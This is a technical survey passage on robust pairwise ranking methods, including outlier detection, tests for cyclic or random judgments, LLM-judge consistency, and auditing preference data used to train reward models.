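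When the honest margins are exact, the true scores give the smallest total absolute error on any graph that meets Agarwal and colleagues' cut condition, which requires more honest pairs than false ones to cross every cut. Suppose we shift each item's true score by h_i. This adds |h_i − h_j| to the error on each honest pair and reduces the error on each false pair by at most |h_i − h_j|. If we arrange the items in order of h, each step between neighbours defines a cut, and |h_i − h_j| is the sum of the steps between i and j. Since more honest pairs than false ones cross each cut, the total increase in error exceeds the total reduction.

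The fit is a linear program, so it can be computed in polynomial time. This shows that, for exact data, an efficient method can recover the scores on every graph that meets the condition, which Agarwal and colleagues had left as an open question. With Gaussian noise and no outliers, however, minimizing absolute error gives less precise scores than least squares, with a variance about 57% larger when there are many comparisons per item.

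Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, use a compromise called Huber's loss, which squares errors up to a cutoff λ and grows linearly beyond it. They show that this is the same as adding an outlier term γ to each judgment and minimising

Σ [ ½ (s_i − s_j + γ − Y_ij)² + λ|γ| ],

where the sum runs over single judgments. The penalty on |γ| sets most outlier terms to exactly zero. Any judgment whose error exceeds λ gets a non-zero term, which marks it as a possible outlier.

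In HodgeRank's terms, the method looks for a few false judgments that explain most of the cyclic remainder. It therefore can't find errors that agree with some set of scores, such as a false result on a bridge. The penalty also makes the outlier terms too small, which biases the scores. Dropping the judgments marked as outliers and refitting with least squares removes this bias if the right judgments were marked. Linearized Bregman Iteration, a simpler method, has less bias and can handle much larger datasets.

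Xu and colleagues prove that their method very probably finds exactly the right outliers under three conditions:

- The outliers' effects on the cyclic remainder must be distinguishable from each other.
- An honest judgment's effect must not look too much like a combination of outliers.
- Every outlier must be large compared with ordinary noise.

Large random comparison graphs usually satisfy the second condition. The third condition fits yes-or-no votes poorly because an honest upset and a false vote look the same. If votes are coded as +1 or −1 and λ is 1, the method flags every vote that contradicts the fitted order. Under BTL, many of those votes are honest and carry information about how close the items are.

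The main simulation avoids this difficulty because its honest votes always match the true order. With 16 items and 1,000 comparisons, the method rated a false vote as more suspicious than an honest one 98% of the time when 30% of votes were false, 90% of the time when 40% were false, and no more often than chance when 50% were false.

Xu and colleagues studied real image-quality data with 23,097 votes from 186 people. For one set of 16 images, they removed the most suspicious 5% of votes, which swapped the order of two pairs of neighbouring images in the ranking. One swap agreed with a 9–6 majority. The other put a blurred image above one with blocky artefacts, although seven of the eleven people who compared them had preferred the blocky one. The researchers then asked 20 more people to judge these two images carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred one. This supports the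 second swap, but it is only one pair. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the original judges differed because some looked at the foreground and others at the whole image, so the removed votes may not have been mistakes.

Basketball provides a clearer example that outliers can be genuine results. Among 1,230 NBA games from the 2010–11 season, the method marked 13 results as surprising, including four heavy losses by the Atlanta Hawks. All 13 were genuine, but removing them moved the Hawks from 18th place to 15th.

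*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds the same kind of outlier term to the BTL likelihood for training reward models. In ordinary maximum likelihood, each vote contributes a gradient of size 1 − P to the score difference, where P is the fitted probability of that vote. The outlier term caps this gradient, so a very surprising vote has no more influence than a moderately surprising one.

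### Low rank plus sparse

Under BTL, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the full table of log-odds has rank 2. Falsified pairs add large errors to a few entries, which usually raises the rank. Robust principal component analysis splits such a table into a low-rank part and a sparse part, and treats the sparse part as the errors.

Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, applied this idea to preferences between language-model responses. Their method fills in missing entries, removes the sparse part, and ranks each response by how many others it beats in the cleaned table. For complete tables, their theorem allows the number of false pairs per response to grow in proportion to n, but only up to about one pair in a thousand.

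They tested it on 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post, with win probabilities constructed from GPT-4 Turbo scores. The method recovered the table exactly with 10% of pairs corrupted and none missing, and with an error of about 1% when another 10% were missing. Adding 15 artificial bad responses allowed exact recovery with 40% of pairs corrupted. These responses gave the method extra information because the researchers assumed that every real response beats them by a known margin.

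Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on three versions of the preference data for 80 prompts, using direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. In an automated comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model won 8.2% of the time with the original data, 0% with corrupted data that favoured dismissive answers, and 10.8% with the recovered data. The recovery undid most of the harm. But the test was favourable because the original tables came from ratings converted into exact BTL probabilities, whereas real votes contain sampling noise. The researchers also warn that their method could remove the views of minority groups, and suggest reviewing the entries it changes.

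*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses a low-rank table to rank language models on many tasks at once. It assumes that a few shared factors explain most differences between tasks, which addresses a shortage of comparisons rather than false ones.

### Guarantees and missing comparisons

Spectral methods have explicit guarantees against bad judges and falsified pairs, but only after a filter has removed suspect data. Byzantine Spectral Ranking, which handles bad judges, requires a record of who cast each vote and advance control over which judges compare which pairs. Agarwal and colleagues' filter, which handles falsified pairs, requires only the results but tolerates far less corruption. If a single bad vote makes a whole pair count as false, even a small share of bad judges corrupts most pairs.

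None of these papers proves a similar guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood with a separate score for each item. Datar and colleagues describe a related 2017 result by Changho Suh and colleagues, which covers bad voters whose preferences are exactly the reverse of the honest voters' preferences. Suh and colleagues' method needs about as many samples as Spectral MLE, which combines a spectral start with likelihood updates. In reward learning, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a bound that adds a term proportional to the number of flipped labels. Its rewards depend on a limited set of features, so the result does not carry over directly to separate item scores.

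This difference in theory doesn't show that spectral methods are more robust. Agarwal and colleagues compared a filtered spectral method with unfiltered maximum likelihood, but they could have run maximum likelihood on the filtered data. Datar and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary Rank Centrality, and they caution that their filter may not suit other ranking methods. Neither group tested a robust likelihood or a least-absolute fit. A fair comparison would give every method the same corrupted data and the same filter, and would include honest judges who disagree.

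It would also need a common measure of damage. For methods that combine complete rankings, *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) use breakdown functions, which give the smallest share of corrupted votes that can move the result by a given distance. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) similarly certifies how many corrupted records a claim about a leaderboard's ranking can withstand. It counts an altered record about twice as heavily as an added one, much as flipping a judgment under maximum likelihood both removes a true result and adds a false one.

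## How can one tell whether the judgments support a ranking at all?

Ranking methods return an order from any well-connected data, including pure noise. Suppose twenty chatbots are equally good, and each pair is compared ten times, with a coin flip deciding each result. The fitted log-scores will still differ by chance, and on average they will give the top chatbot about a 63% chance of beating the bottom one. The scores alone don't show that the order is meaningless, so the analyst has to look for evidence in the judgments themselves.

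### Counting circular triads

The oldest check dates from 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith wanted to measure the reliability of a judge who compares every pair of items once. They counted circular triads, which are triples where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The win totals are enough to find the count. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and in a circular triad none does. An item with s_i wins beats both others in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triples, so the number of circular triads is

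T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The largest possible number, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

which is 1 for a record without cycles and 0 for the most cyclic record possible.

In the eight-item example used earlier to illustrate SerialRank, every result follows the true order except the eighth item's win over the third. The items have 7, 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which implies that 52 of the 56 triples are transitive. The other four are circular, and the maximum is 20, so ζ is 0.8. Each circular triple consists of the third item, the eighth and one of the four ranked between them. If the eighth item had beaten the seventh instead, there would be no circular triples, because a ranking with those two items swapped would fit every result. The coefficient can therefore fail to reveal mistakes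 between neighbours.

The ζ expected from random judgments depends on the number of items, n. If each judgment is a coin flip, a quarter of all triples are circular on average, and the expected ζ is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. This gives 0.75 for three items, 0.3 for eight and 0.09 for thirty. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports a matching figure of 0.1 for a learning algorithm that guesses at random on thirty cases. A ζ of 0.75 is therefore strong evidence of order among thirty items, even though it is unremarkable for three.

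When ties are allowed, a triple is also inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. With four items and no ties, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be when ties are allowed. Error bars for ζ are also hard to calculate. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, show that the number of circular triads can fluctuate in three ways, depending on the underlying win probabilities. Their procedure tests which case applies and then builds a confidence interval for it, but it requires a result for every pair.

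On such complete records, circular triads carry the same information as HodgeRank's curl. If each result counts as a margin of +1 or −1, the margins around a triangle add up to ±3 when it is circular and ±1 when it is not. Working through the least-squares fit gives

gradient share = 2(n + 1)/(3n) − 16T/[n²(n − 1)].

For the eight items, this is 61%. Even without circular triads it would be only 75%, because single wins and losses can't show that some items are further apart than others. The formula doesn't hold when pairs are missing or have different numbers of votes, so those cases need another baseline.

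### Comparing the ranking with random directions

Luo and Liu provide one with a test called SigRank, which works on any connected comparison graph:

1. Calculate the gradient share of the observed margins.
2. Keep the graph, the weights and the size of every margin, but choose each margin's direction by an independent coin flip.
3. Calculate the gradient share again, and repeat for every pattern of directions or for a large random sample of them.
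4. Report the p-value, which is the fraction of patterns with a gradient share at least as large as the observed one.

The three answers had margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which allow eight patterns of directions. Six of these have a gradient share of 62% or more, so the p-value is 0.75. Reversing every direction leaves the share unchanged, so at least two of the eight patterns tie for the highest share, and the p-value could not have been below 0.25 with margins of these sizes.

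If each of the thirty votes counts as a separate margin, there are far more patterns and the p-value is 0.21. Coin flips would fit a ranking at least this well about one time in five, so the votes are weak evidence that the answers differ in quality.

Luo and Liu illustrate the test with two records for five items, one of which is the earlier example without upsets. In both records, judges compared the same eight of the ten pairs twice each, and the two votes on each pair agreed. Each record therefore has sixteen votes and 65,536 possible patterns of directions.

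The record without upsets has a gradient share of 0.8625, which 28 patterns reach, giving a p-value of 0.0004. In the second record, the results form several incompatible cycles. Its gradient share is 0.0625, which 59,116 patterns equal or exceed, so the p-value is 0.902. Unlike the first record, the second has a finite maximum-likelihood solution, so finite scores are not evidence that a ranking is real.

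Several triangles together can provide evidence for a ranking even though a single triangle without a cycle proves nothing, since six of a triangle's eight possible patterns have no cycle. Suppose eleven triangles share one item O, and in each triangle O beats both other items and one of those beats the other. If the judgments were random, the chance that all eleven triangles would be free of cycles is (3/4)¹¹, or about 0.04.

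Wrong labels weaken the evidence quickly. Luo and Liu consider how far the gradient share exceeds its average for random directions. They prove that reversing each direction independently with probability ε multiplies this excess by (1 − 2ε)² on average, so an error rate of 10% removes 36% of it.

A small p-value shows that some set of scores fits the margins better than would be expected by chance. The scores may still explain only a small part of the data, particularly when there are thousands of votes, so the gradient share and the p-value are both worth reporting.

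### When votes depend on each other

An analyst who trusts the BTL model can test for a ranking more directly by checking whether the data are compatible with equal scores for all items. This test assumes that votes are independent, but in practice one person may vote several times on the same pair, or many votes may come from similar prompts. A run of identical votes then contains less information than the same number of independent votes would.

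Luo and Liu simulated this problem with 18 equally good items, 54 compared pairs and nine votes per pair. With independent votes, the BTL-based test and SigRank both had false-alarm rates of about 5%, as intended. The BTL-based test's rate rose to 59% when votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.10, and to 99% when the correlation was 0.40. SigRank's rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.3% throughout.

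When each pair gets nine votes, a correlation of τ between those votes multiplies the variance of the pair's win count by 1 + 8τ. This tends to produce larger margins, which count as evidence of unequal scores in the BTL-based test. SigRank keeps the observed sizes of the margins and tests only their directions, which are still fair coin flips if the items are equally good.

This protection reduces the chance of detecting a real ranking. In one setting with unequal scores and independent votes, the BTL-based test detected the difference 70% of the time and SigRank 52%. SigRank's rate fell to 13% at a correlation of 0.40, since correlated votes carry less information. SigRank also doesn't protect against dependence between pairs. If one judge's habits affect the results of many pairs, the directions of those pairs are no longer independent, and SigRank's p-values can be misleading too.

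### Two groups of chatbots

Luo and Liu also applied both tests to 22,998 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models and 20 languages. They treated the margin for each pair of models in each language as one unit and fitted one set of scores across all languages.

For eight models related to LLaMA, both tests found a ranking. The 2,684 votes gave 169 margins. The scores explained 79.8% of the squared margins, compared with an average of 26.4% for random directions, and none of 199,999 random patterns did as well.

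The Pythia group has only two models, *oasst-pythia-12b* and *dolly-v2-12b*. The first won 109 of 164 votes, and the BTL-based test rejected equal scores with a p-value of about 0.00005 after correction for testing four groups. SigRank's uncorrected p-value was 0.27. Two models can't form a cycle, so here the remainder measures disagreement between languages. The gradient share was 75.8%, but random directions averaged 67.8% because a few languages supplied most of the votes. When every language had equal weight, the share fell to 7%.

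The conflict is smaller than it looks. If the votes are independent, the first model clearly did better in this sample, but it remains uncertain whether people prefer it across languages. SigRank's input had only seven non-zero margins, so its failure to find a ranking is weak evidence that none exists.

Even when judgments support a ranking, first place can depend on a small fraction of them. SigRank detected a ranking in the English votes, but removing 139 carefully chosen votes out of 20,670 moved Claude Instant ahead of GPT-4 into first place.

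### Testing for too much cyclicity

The null hypothesis of a lack-of-fit test is that scores explain everything except noise, and the test rejects it if the cyclic remainder is too large. Singh and Davidov developed such tests for numerical margins, based on the weighted sum of squares of HodgeRank's remainder. With Gaussian noise and no true cycles, this sum divided by the noise variance follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of compared pairs minus the n − 1 free score differences.

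The two kinds of test can give any combination of results. A standard goodness-of-fit test of BTL on the three answers gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the thirty votes are compatible with BTL scores. They are also compatible with coin flips. If each pair had been compared 1,000 times with the same win rates, the tests would reject both BTL and coin flips.

The three answers showed that margins can have a cyclic part even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Singh and Davidov find when the majorities do form one by taking a ranking of three items, with neighbours α apart, and adding a cycle of size β to the margins. Any positive β violates the score model, but the majorities form a cycle only when β exceeds 2α.

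Using the sizes of margins makes these tests much more sensitive than counting circular triads. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles in the true margins, Singh and Davidov detected the lack of fit 82% of the time with a test that uses margin sizes. The Kendall–Smith count, which uses only the majority winner of each pair, detected it 8% of the time. A version that counted triangles with unusually large sums detected it 50% of the time.

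These tests can detect a cycle only among three items that have all been compared with each other, and they must distinguish cycles from noise. If each pair is compared repeatedly, the variation within pairs gives an estimate of the noise. If each pair is compared only once, the analyst has to know the noise level or specify in advance which items might be cyclic. SigRank requires neither, because it starts by assuming that the direction of every comparison is random.

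Singh and Davidov applied their main test to nine NBA basketball seasons, and it rejected the score model in every one. The p-value was 0.045 for 2023–24 and below 0.0002 for every other season. But the cycles were not very stable. A team in a cycle one season had about a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Some of the lack of fit may also come from home advantage or changes in form, since their model gives each pair of teams a single expected margin for the whole season.

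For yes-or-no judgments, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, built a test from Rank Centrality's random walk. Under BTL, the long-run shares π satisfy

(π_i + π_j) · P(j beats i) = π_j

for every compared pair. The test adds up the squared differences between the two sides. It uses only pairs with at least two comparisons, because estimating a squared probability without bias takes two independent results.

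If each pair of n items is compared L times, the smallest departure from BTL that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nL), measured as the typical error in a win probability under the best-fitting BTL model. Tests can therefore detect smaller departures as items are added, even if L stays fixed, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of scores. This matters because a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make BTL scores and win totals rank the items differently.

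In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) extended this work to models that replace BTL's curve with other S-shaped curves. They fit the scores by maximum likelihood on half of the data, measure the misfit on the other half, and set the threshold by simulating data from the model. They applied the test to the most frequently compared language models on Chatbot Arena, splitting the votes at random many times. With only a few language models, the misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits. This rose to about 60% with 21 language models, both for BTL and for Thurstone's version with a normal curve.

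This suggests that a single set of scores fits a large leaderboard less well than a small one, but it doesn't show that cycles cause the misfit. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer appeared first, and a preference for the first answer also violates their statistical models. An analyst would need to separate out the effect of position before concluding that the judgments contain cycles.

### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

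A single table of judgments also can't show whether a judge would give the same answers again. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure consistency within a run by ζ and stability between runs by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Consistency within a run, measured by ζ, and agreement between runs, measured by τ, can each be high without the other. A judge who shuffles the items before each run and answers according to the shuffled order produces no circular triads, so ζ is 1, but the ranking is different each time. A judge who repeats the same cyclic answers in every run has a τ of 1 but a low ζ.

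The researchers tested three small open language models on records from homelessness services in St. Louis and from a hospital emergency department in Boston. The models had to decide which of two households was more vulnerable, or which of two patients to see first. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families, 561 young people and 500 patients. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware because the records are sensitive. All three models are far weaker than today's leading ones.

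For each group, the researchers sampled 40% of the pairs, ranked everyone with Rank Centrality, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. They estimated ζ from the triples in which all three pairs had been compared. For large groups, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the fraction of those triples that are circular.

| Cases | Llama: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: τ |
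|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ in all four groups, and Qwen had the highest τ. The contrast is clear for families, where Qwen had both the most circular triads and the most stable ranking. Elsewhere, Qwen's lead in stability is only about 0.001, which is too small to mean much when each figure compares just two runs. The study shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is weaker evidence that Qwen is generally the more stable judge.

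The amount of data also affects the measures differently. In a simulation with 30 items, the average estimate of ζ was about 0.86 whether judges had compared 20% of the pairs or all of them, while τ rose from about 0.55 to 1 because the repeated samples came from the same full set of results and eventually became identical. Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with every pair among about 30 representative cases, which takes 435 comparisons. If ζ is high but rankings change from run to run, more comparisons should help. If ζ is low, comparing more pairs won't fix the inconsistency, but repeated votes on the same pairs can still average out random mistakes, so their statement that more data won't fix it doesn't always hold.

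Their evidence doesn't show that the mistakes of LLM judges are independent of how far apart two cases are. They infer this because the fraction of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas it falls towards zero in a BTL model with equally spaced log-scores. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same group, and a random subset has the same expected fraction of circular triads as the whole group, whatever model describes the judge.

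### Biases that leave no trace

Consistently biased judgments can do well on all of these tests, just as they can leave a small HodgeRank remainder. If a triage model always put the older of two patients first, ζ and τ would both be 1, and the SigRank test would show overwhelming evidence of a ranking. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect this kind of bias.

More comparisons from the same judge wouldn't reveal the bias. Detecting it takes outside information, such as the severity scores that nurses assigned to the emergency patients, or an experiment that changes only the age in a patient's record.

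## What can these methods find in the data behind reward models?

Least-squares and spectral methods can find contradictory judgments only where the comparisons form loops. Many datasets used to train reward models have no loops, because each prompt comes with two responses that someone compared once. The methods become useful when a prompt has more responses, when several judges compare the same pairs, or when the analyst treats the models that generated the responses as the items to be ranked.

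### From choices to a reward model

A typical preference record contains a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model is a neural network that gives any response y a score r(x, y), and training minimises the average of

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))].

This is the BTL likelihood with r in place of the log-score θ. Each record pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The reward model then guides reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns to write responses that score highly.

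*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero, because the formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) ask why BTL should work when so few responses are compared with each other. They derive a convergence rate for neural networks that score responses from embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text). They also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which an ordinary classifier can learn to do too.

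### Separate pairs have no loops

The number of independent loops in a comparison graph is the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus the number of connected pieces. HH-RLHF has 160,000 separate pairs, so its graph has 160,000 − 320,000 + 160,000 = 0 independent loops. With no loops, HodgeRank reproduces every margin exactly, so the gradient share is 100% even if every label is wrong. Rank Centrality gives the chosen response in each pair the entire score. Asking more people about the same pair would show how much they disagree but not create a loop.

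Other datasets record more. *UltraFeedback* (2023) had GPT-4 rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Four responses form six pairs, enough for three independent loops. But if the analyst derives the pairs from each response's average rating, the margins are differences between those averages, so they can't contain a cycle even if the ratings are bad.

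*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes several collections of judgments on AI-generated images and adds a new one, in which professional designers compared graphic designs.

| Dataset | Judgments on each prompt | Cycles within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One choice between two responses | Impossible |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings of four responses | Impossible with average ratings |
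| ImageReward | A ranking of four to nine images | Impossible within one ranking |
| HPSv2, test set | Ten people's rankings of nine generated images | Possible among the majorities |
| TASTE | Five designers' choices on all six pairs of four images | Possible for each designer and among the majorities |

An analyst with only separate pairs can still look for records that a trained reward model contradicts. One method reviewed in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the records where the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one is smallest. The method depends on what the models have learned from other prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that cycles also appear across groups of similar prompts and responses. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels in these cycles that contradict a trusted reward model.

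### Several responses to one prompt

When each prompt has at least three responses and most pairs have votes, an audit can run as follows.

1. Build a graph for each prompt, with the responses as nodes. Show each pair in both orders, and record the number of votes m_ij, the margin and who voted.
2. Fit HodgeRank scores and compare the gradient share with its average for random directions, which is 50% for four responses with equal votes on every pair.
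3. Divide each pair's remainder by 1 − m_ij R_ij, where R_ij is the effective resistance when every pair has resistance 1/m_ij. The result is the gap between the observed margin and the margin that all the other pairs predict. Rank the pairs by this gap, measured in standard errors.
4. Read the responses and votes for the pairs at the top of the list, along with some unflagged pairs for comparison.
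5. Reverse a label only if inspection shows that it is wrong. Otherwise collect more votes, or give the pair less weight, and refit.

Step 3 is impossible for a pair that is the only link between two groups of responses, because m_ij R_ij is then 1.

Suppose ten people compare each pair of four responses, A, B, C and D. A beats B 6 to 4, C 7 to 3 and D 8 to 2. B beats C 6 to 4 and D 7 to 3, and C beats D 6 to 4. The margins fit the order A, B, C, D perfectly. But someone enters the A–D result backwards, so the file has D beating A 8 to 2.

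| Pair | Observed margin | Fitted margin | Remainder | Margin the other pairs predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A over D | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B over D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| C over D | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The fit now ranks B first, with A and D tied, and the gradient share is only 10%. The A–D pair has the largest remainder. Without that pair, the other five margins fit the original order exactly.

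The gap of 1.2 on the A–D pair is about 2.7 standard errors. If the gaps came only from noise, at least one of the six would be that large on up to about 4% of prompts. A dataset of 10,000 such prompts could therefore have around 400 false alarms, so larger datasets need a stricter threshold. One vote per pair provides even less information. If the only error is a reversed result between A and C, the cycle runs through A, B and C, and all three pairs have the same remainder, so the remainders don't identify which result was reversed.

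### Models as the items

A dataset with no loops within any prompt can still have loops between models when its prompts are combined. UltraFeedback has responses from four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, for each of about 64,000 prompts, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Each prompt therefore provides comparisons for six pairs of models, and each of the 136 possible pairs gets about 2,800 comparisons.

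To audit these data, an analyst can count how often each model's response got the higher rating in each pair of models, with ties as half a win each, then fit HodgeRank to the log-odds and rank the pairs by their remainders. In a close contest, the log-odds for one pair have a standard error of about 0.04, so even small departures from the fitted scores are visible. The analyst can then split the comparisons in the pairs with the largest remainders by type of task and source of prompt. If one model beats another only on coding, the remainder reflects a difference in skills, but an odd result confined to one batch of prompts may be a rating error.

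This kind of audit can justify rating a batch again, but not reversing single labels. The remainder is calculated for a pair of models, so it doesn't show which of the 2,800 records are wrong. A weaker model also sometimes writes the better response, so a label that favors it may be correct.

### Several judges on the same pairs

Data from several judges can show whether a cycle comes from one judge's inconsistency or from differences between judges. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calculates the margins for three judges with the rankings in Condorcet's example. The averaged margins are entirely cyclic, but the gradient share for each judge separately is 89%, the highest possible with three unanimous wins. Each judge is consistent, so deleting one result as a mistake would misrepresent their preferences.

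To audit the judges, an analyst keeps a separate table for each one, fits one set of scores to the pooled data, and subtracts the fitted margins from each judge's own margins. The analyst then sorts the remainders by judge and type of response. Remainders with no consistent direction suggest a careless judge, who should get less weight. Remainders that consistently favour one type of response suggest that the judge has different tastes or expertise, and someone should read examples before changing anything.

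Several 2026 models weight judges automatically. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the score difference θ_i − θ_j by a number γ_k for each judge k. A judge who barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones gets a small γ_k and so has less influence. *Who can we trust?* (2026) does something similar with the probabilities that LLM judges give, using all pairs of responses within each context.

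A single number per judge can't represent judges who want different things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, therefore set the log-odds that judge k prefers i to j to

γ_k (μ_i − μ_j) + u_k · (v_i − v_j),

where μ holds the consensus scores and the second term holds the judge's systematic departures from them. In their example, response A is correct but terse code, B is polished code with a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks them A, B, C, and two general judges rank them B, A, C. In the pooled data A beats B only 31% of the time, and more votes would only make B's lead more certain. The model reveals the disagreement, but its consensus still puts B first, so the analyst has to decide whether the expert's view should count for more. The main version of the model also needs each judge's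 comparisons to connect all the items, which rules out judges who saw only separate pairs.

### Removing cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, compared several ranking methods as sources of reward during training. Their own method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), starts with an LLM judge that compares every pair in a group of responses. It then has four steps:

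1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, and none for a tie.
2. Put the responses in order. Repeatedly move any unbeaten response to the front and any response without a win to the back. If there is neither, take the one with the most wins minus losses next.
3. Delete every arrow that points backwards in this order.
4. Set each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

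Such arrows are deleted because a serious mistake tends to create many cycles. If a judgment reverses two responses that are d places apart in the true ranking, each of the d − 1 responses between them forms a cycle with the two whenever it was judged correctly against both.

With four responses per prompt, the judges produced a cycle on 5% to 9% of prompts, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin flips would produce one on 62.5%. A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a judge that calls many ties has fewer results that could form a cycle. With one set of instructions, Qwen3-32B had cycles on 2.3% of prompts and was 76.8% accurate. Another set raised both figures, to 6.7% and 85.7%.

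The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Source of reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Share of wins | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Reversing results instead of removing them | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
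| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |

TCR's lead over HodgeRank is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7, and there is reason to doubt that most of the other differences are meaningful. If the judge picks a winner in every pair, HodgeRank's scores rise in exact proportion to the share of wins, and the two become identical once the training algorithm puts the rewards for each prompt on a common scale. The 0.9-point difference between their rows must therefore come from ties or chance. TCR's rewards also match the share of wins on any prompt without ties or cycles. TCR's advantage over the share of wins is clearer on the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test, where it scores 8.06 against 7.58 out of 10. The comparison with HodgeRank and Rank Centrality covered only Arena-Hard.

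Rank Centrality probably scores low because it handles undefeated items poorly. With one judgment per pair, no cycle and no regularisation, it gives the best response all the reward, however much the others differ in quality.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add up several judges' preferences on each pair, then remove cycles by deleting results, using an approximate method to minimise the total weight deleted. They then rank each response by how many others can be reached from it by following arrows from winner to loser. GPT-4o's judgments contained a cycle on 64% of coding problems and 38% of maths problems. These rates are not comparable with those for TCR, because each problem had ten responses, which form 120 triples instead of four.

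Three small judges then chose among ten responses from a larger model. The average score on five benchmarks was 54.9 when cycles were kept and 56.1 when they were removed. With a single judge, removing cycles raised the average by 0.9 to 2.0 points for each of the four judges tested. The gains are consistent but small, and the reported averages have no error bars. The accompanying proof assumes the judges make independent mistakes, so it doesn't cover a bias they share.

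### Noise or real preferences?

Removing cycles makes sense if one correct order exists and the judge sometimes errs. This assumption is plausible for maths problems, where an answer is right or wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues make it for all prompts when they attribute cycles mainly to random error, so their theory can't serve as evidence for it.

Cycles can instead come from people who want different things, as in the earlier Condorcet example. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude from such cycles that no reward model can fully represent a population's preferences. They favour Nash learning from human feedback, which models the probability of each pairwise preference and searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats. In that example, the mix uses each response a third of the time. They prove that, without ties, the result includes more than one response exactly when no single response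 beats every other by majority. A system that maximises a single reward tends to settle on one response even when no such winner exists.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how much a real cycle raises a reward model's loss. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3. The model minimizes its loss by giving all three the same score, which yields an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities. More data won't close this gap. In general, the minimum extra loss grows with the square of the sum of the log-odds around each triangle, and HodgeRank's curl is based on the same sum. A model that can't distinguish some of the responses may not represent the cycle, but it loses other information. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total extra loss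 was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

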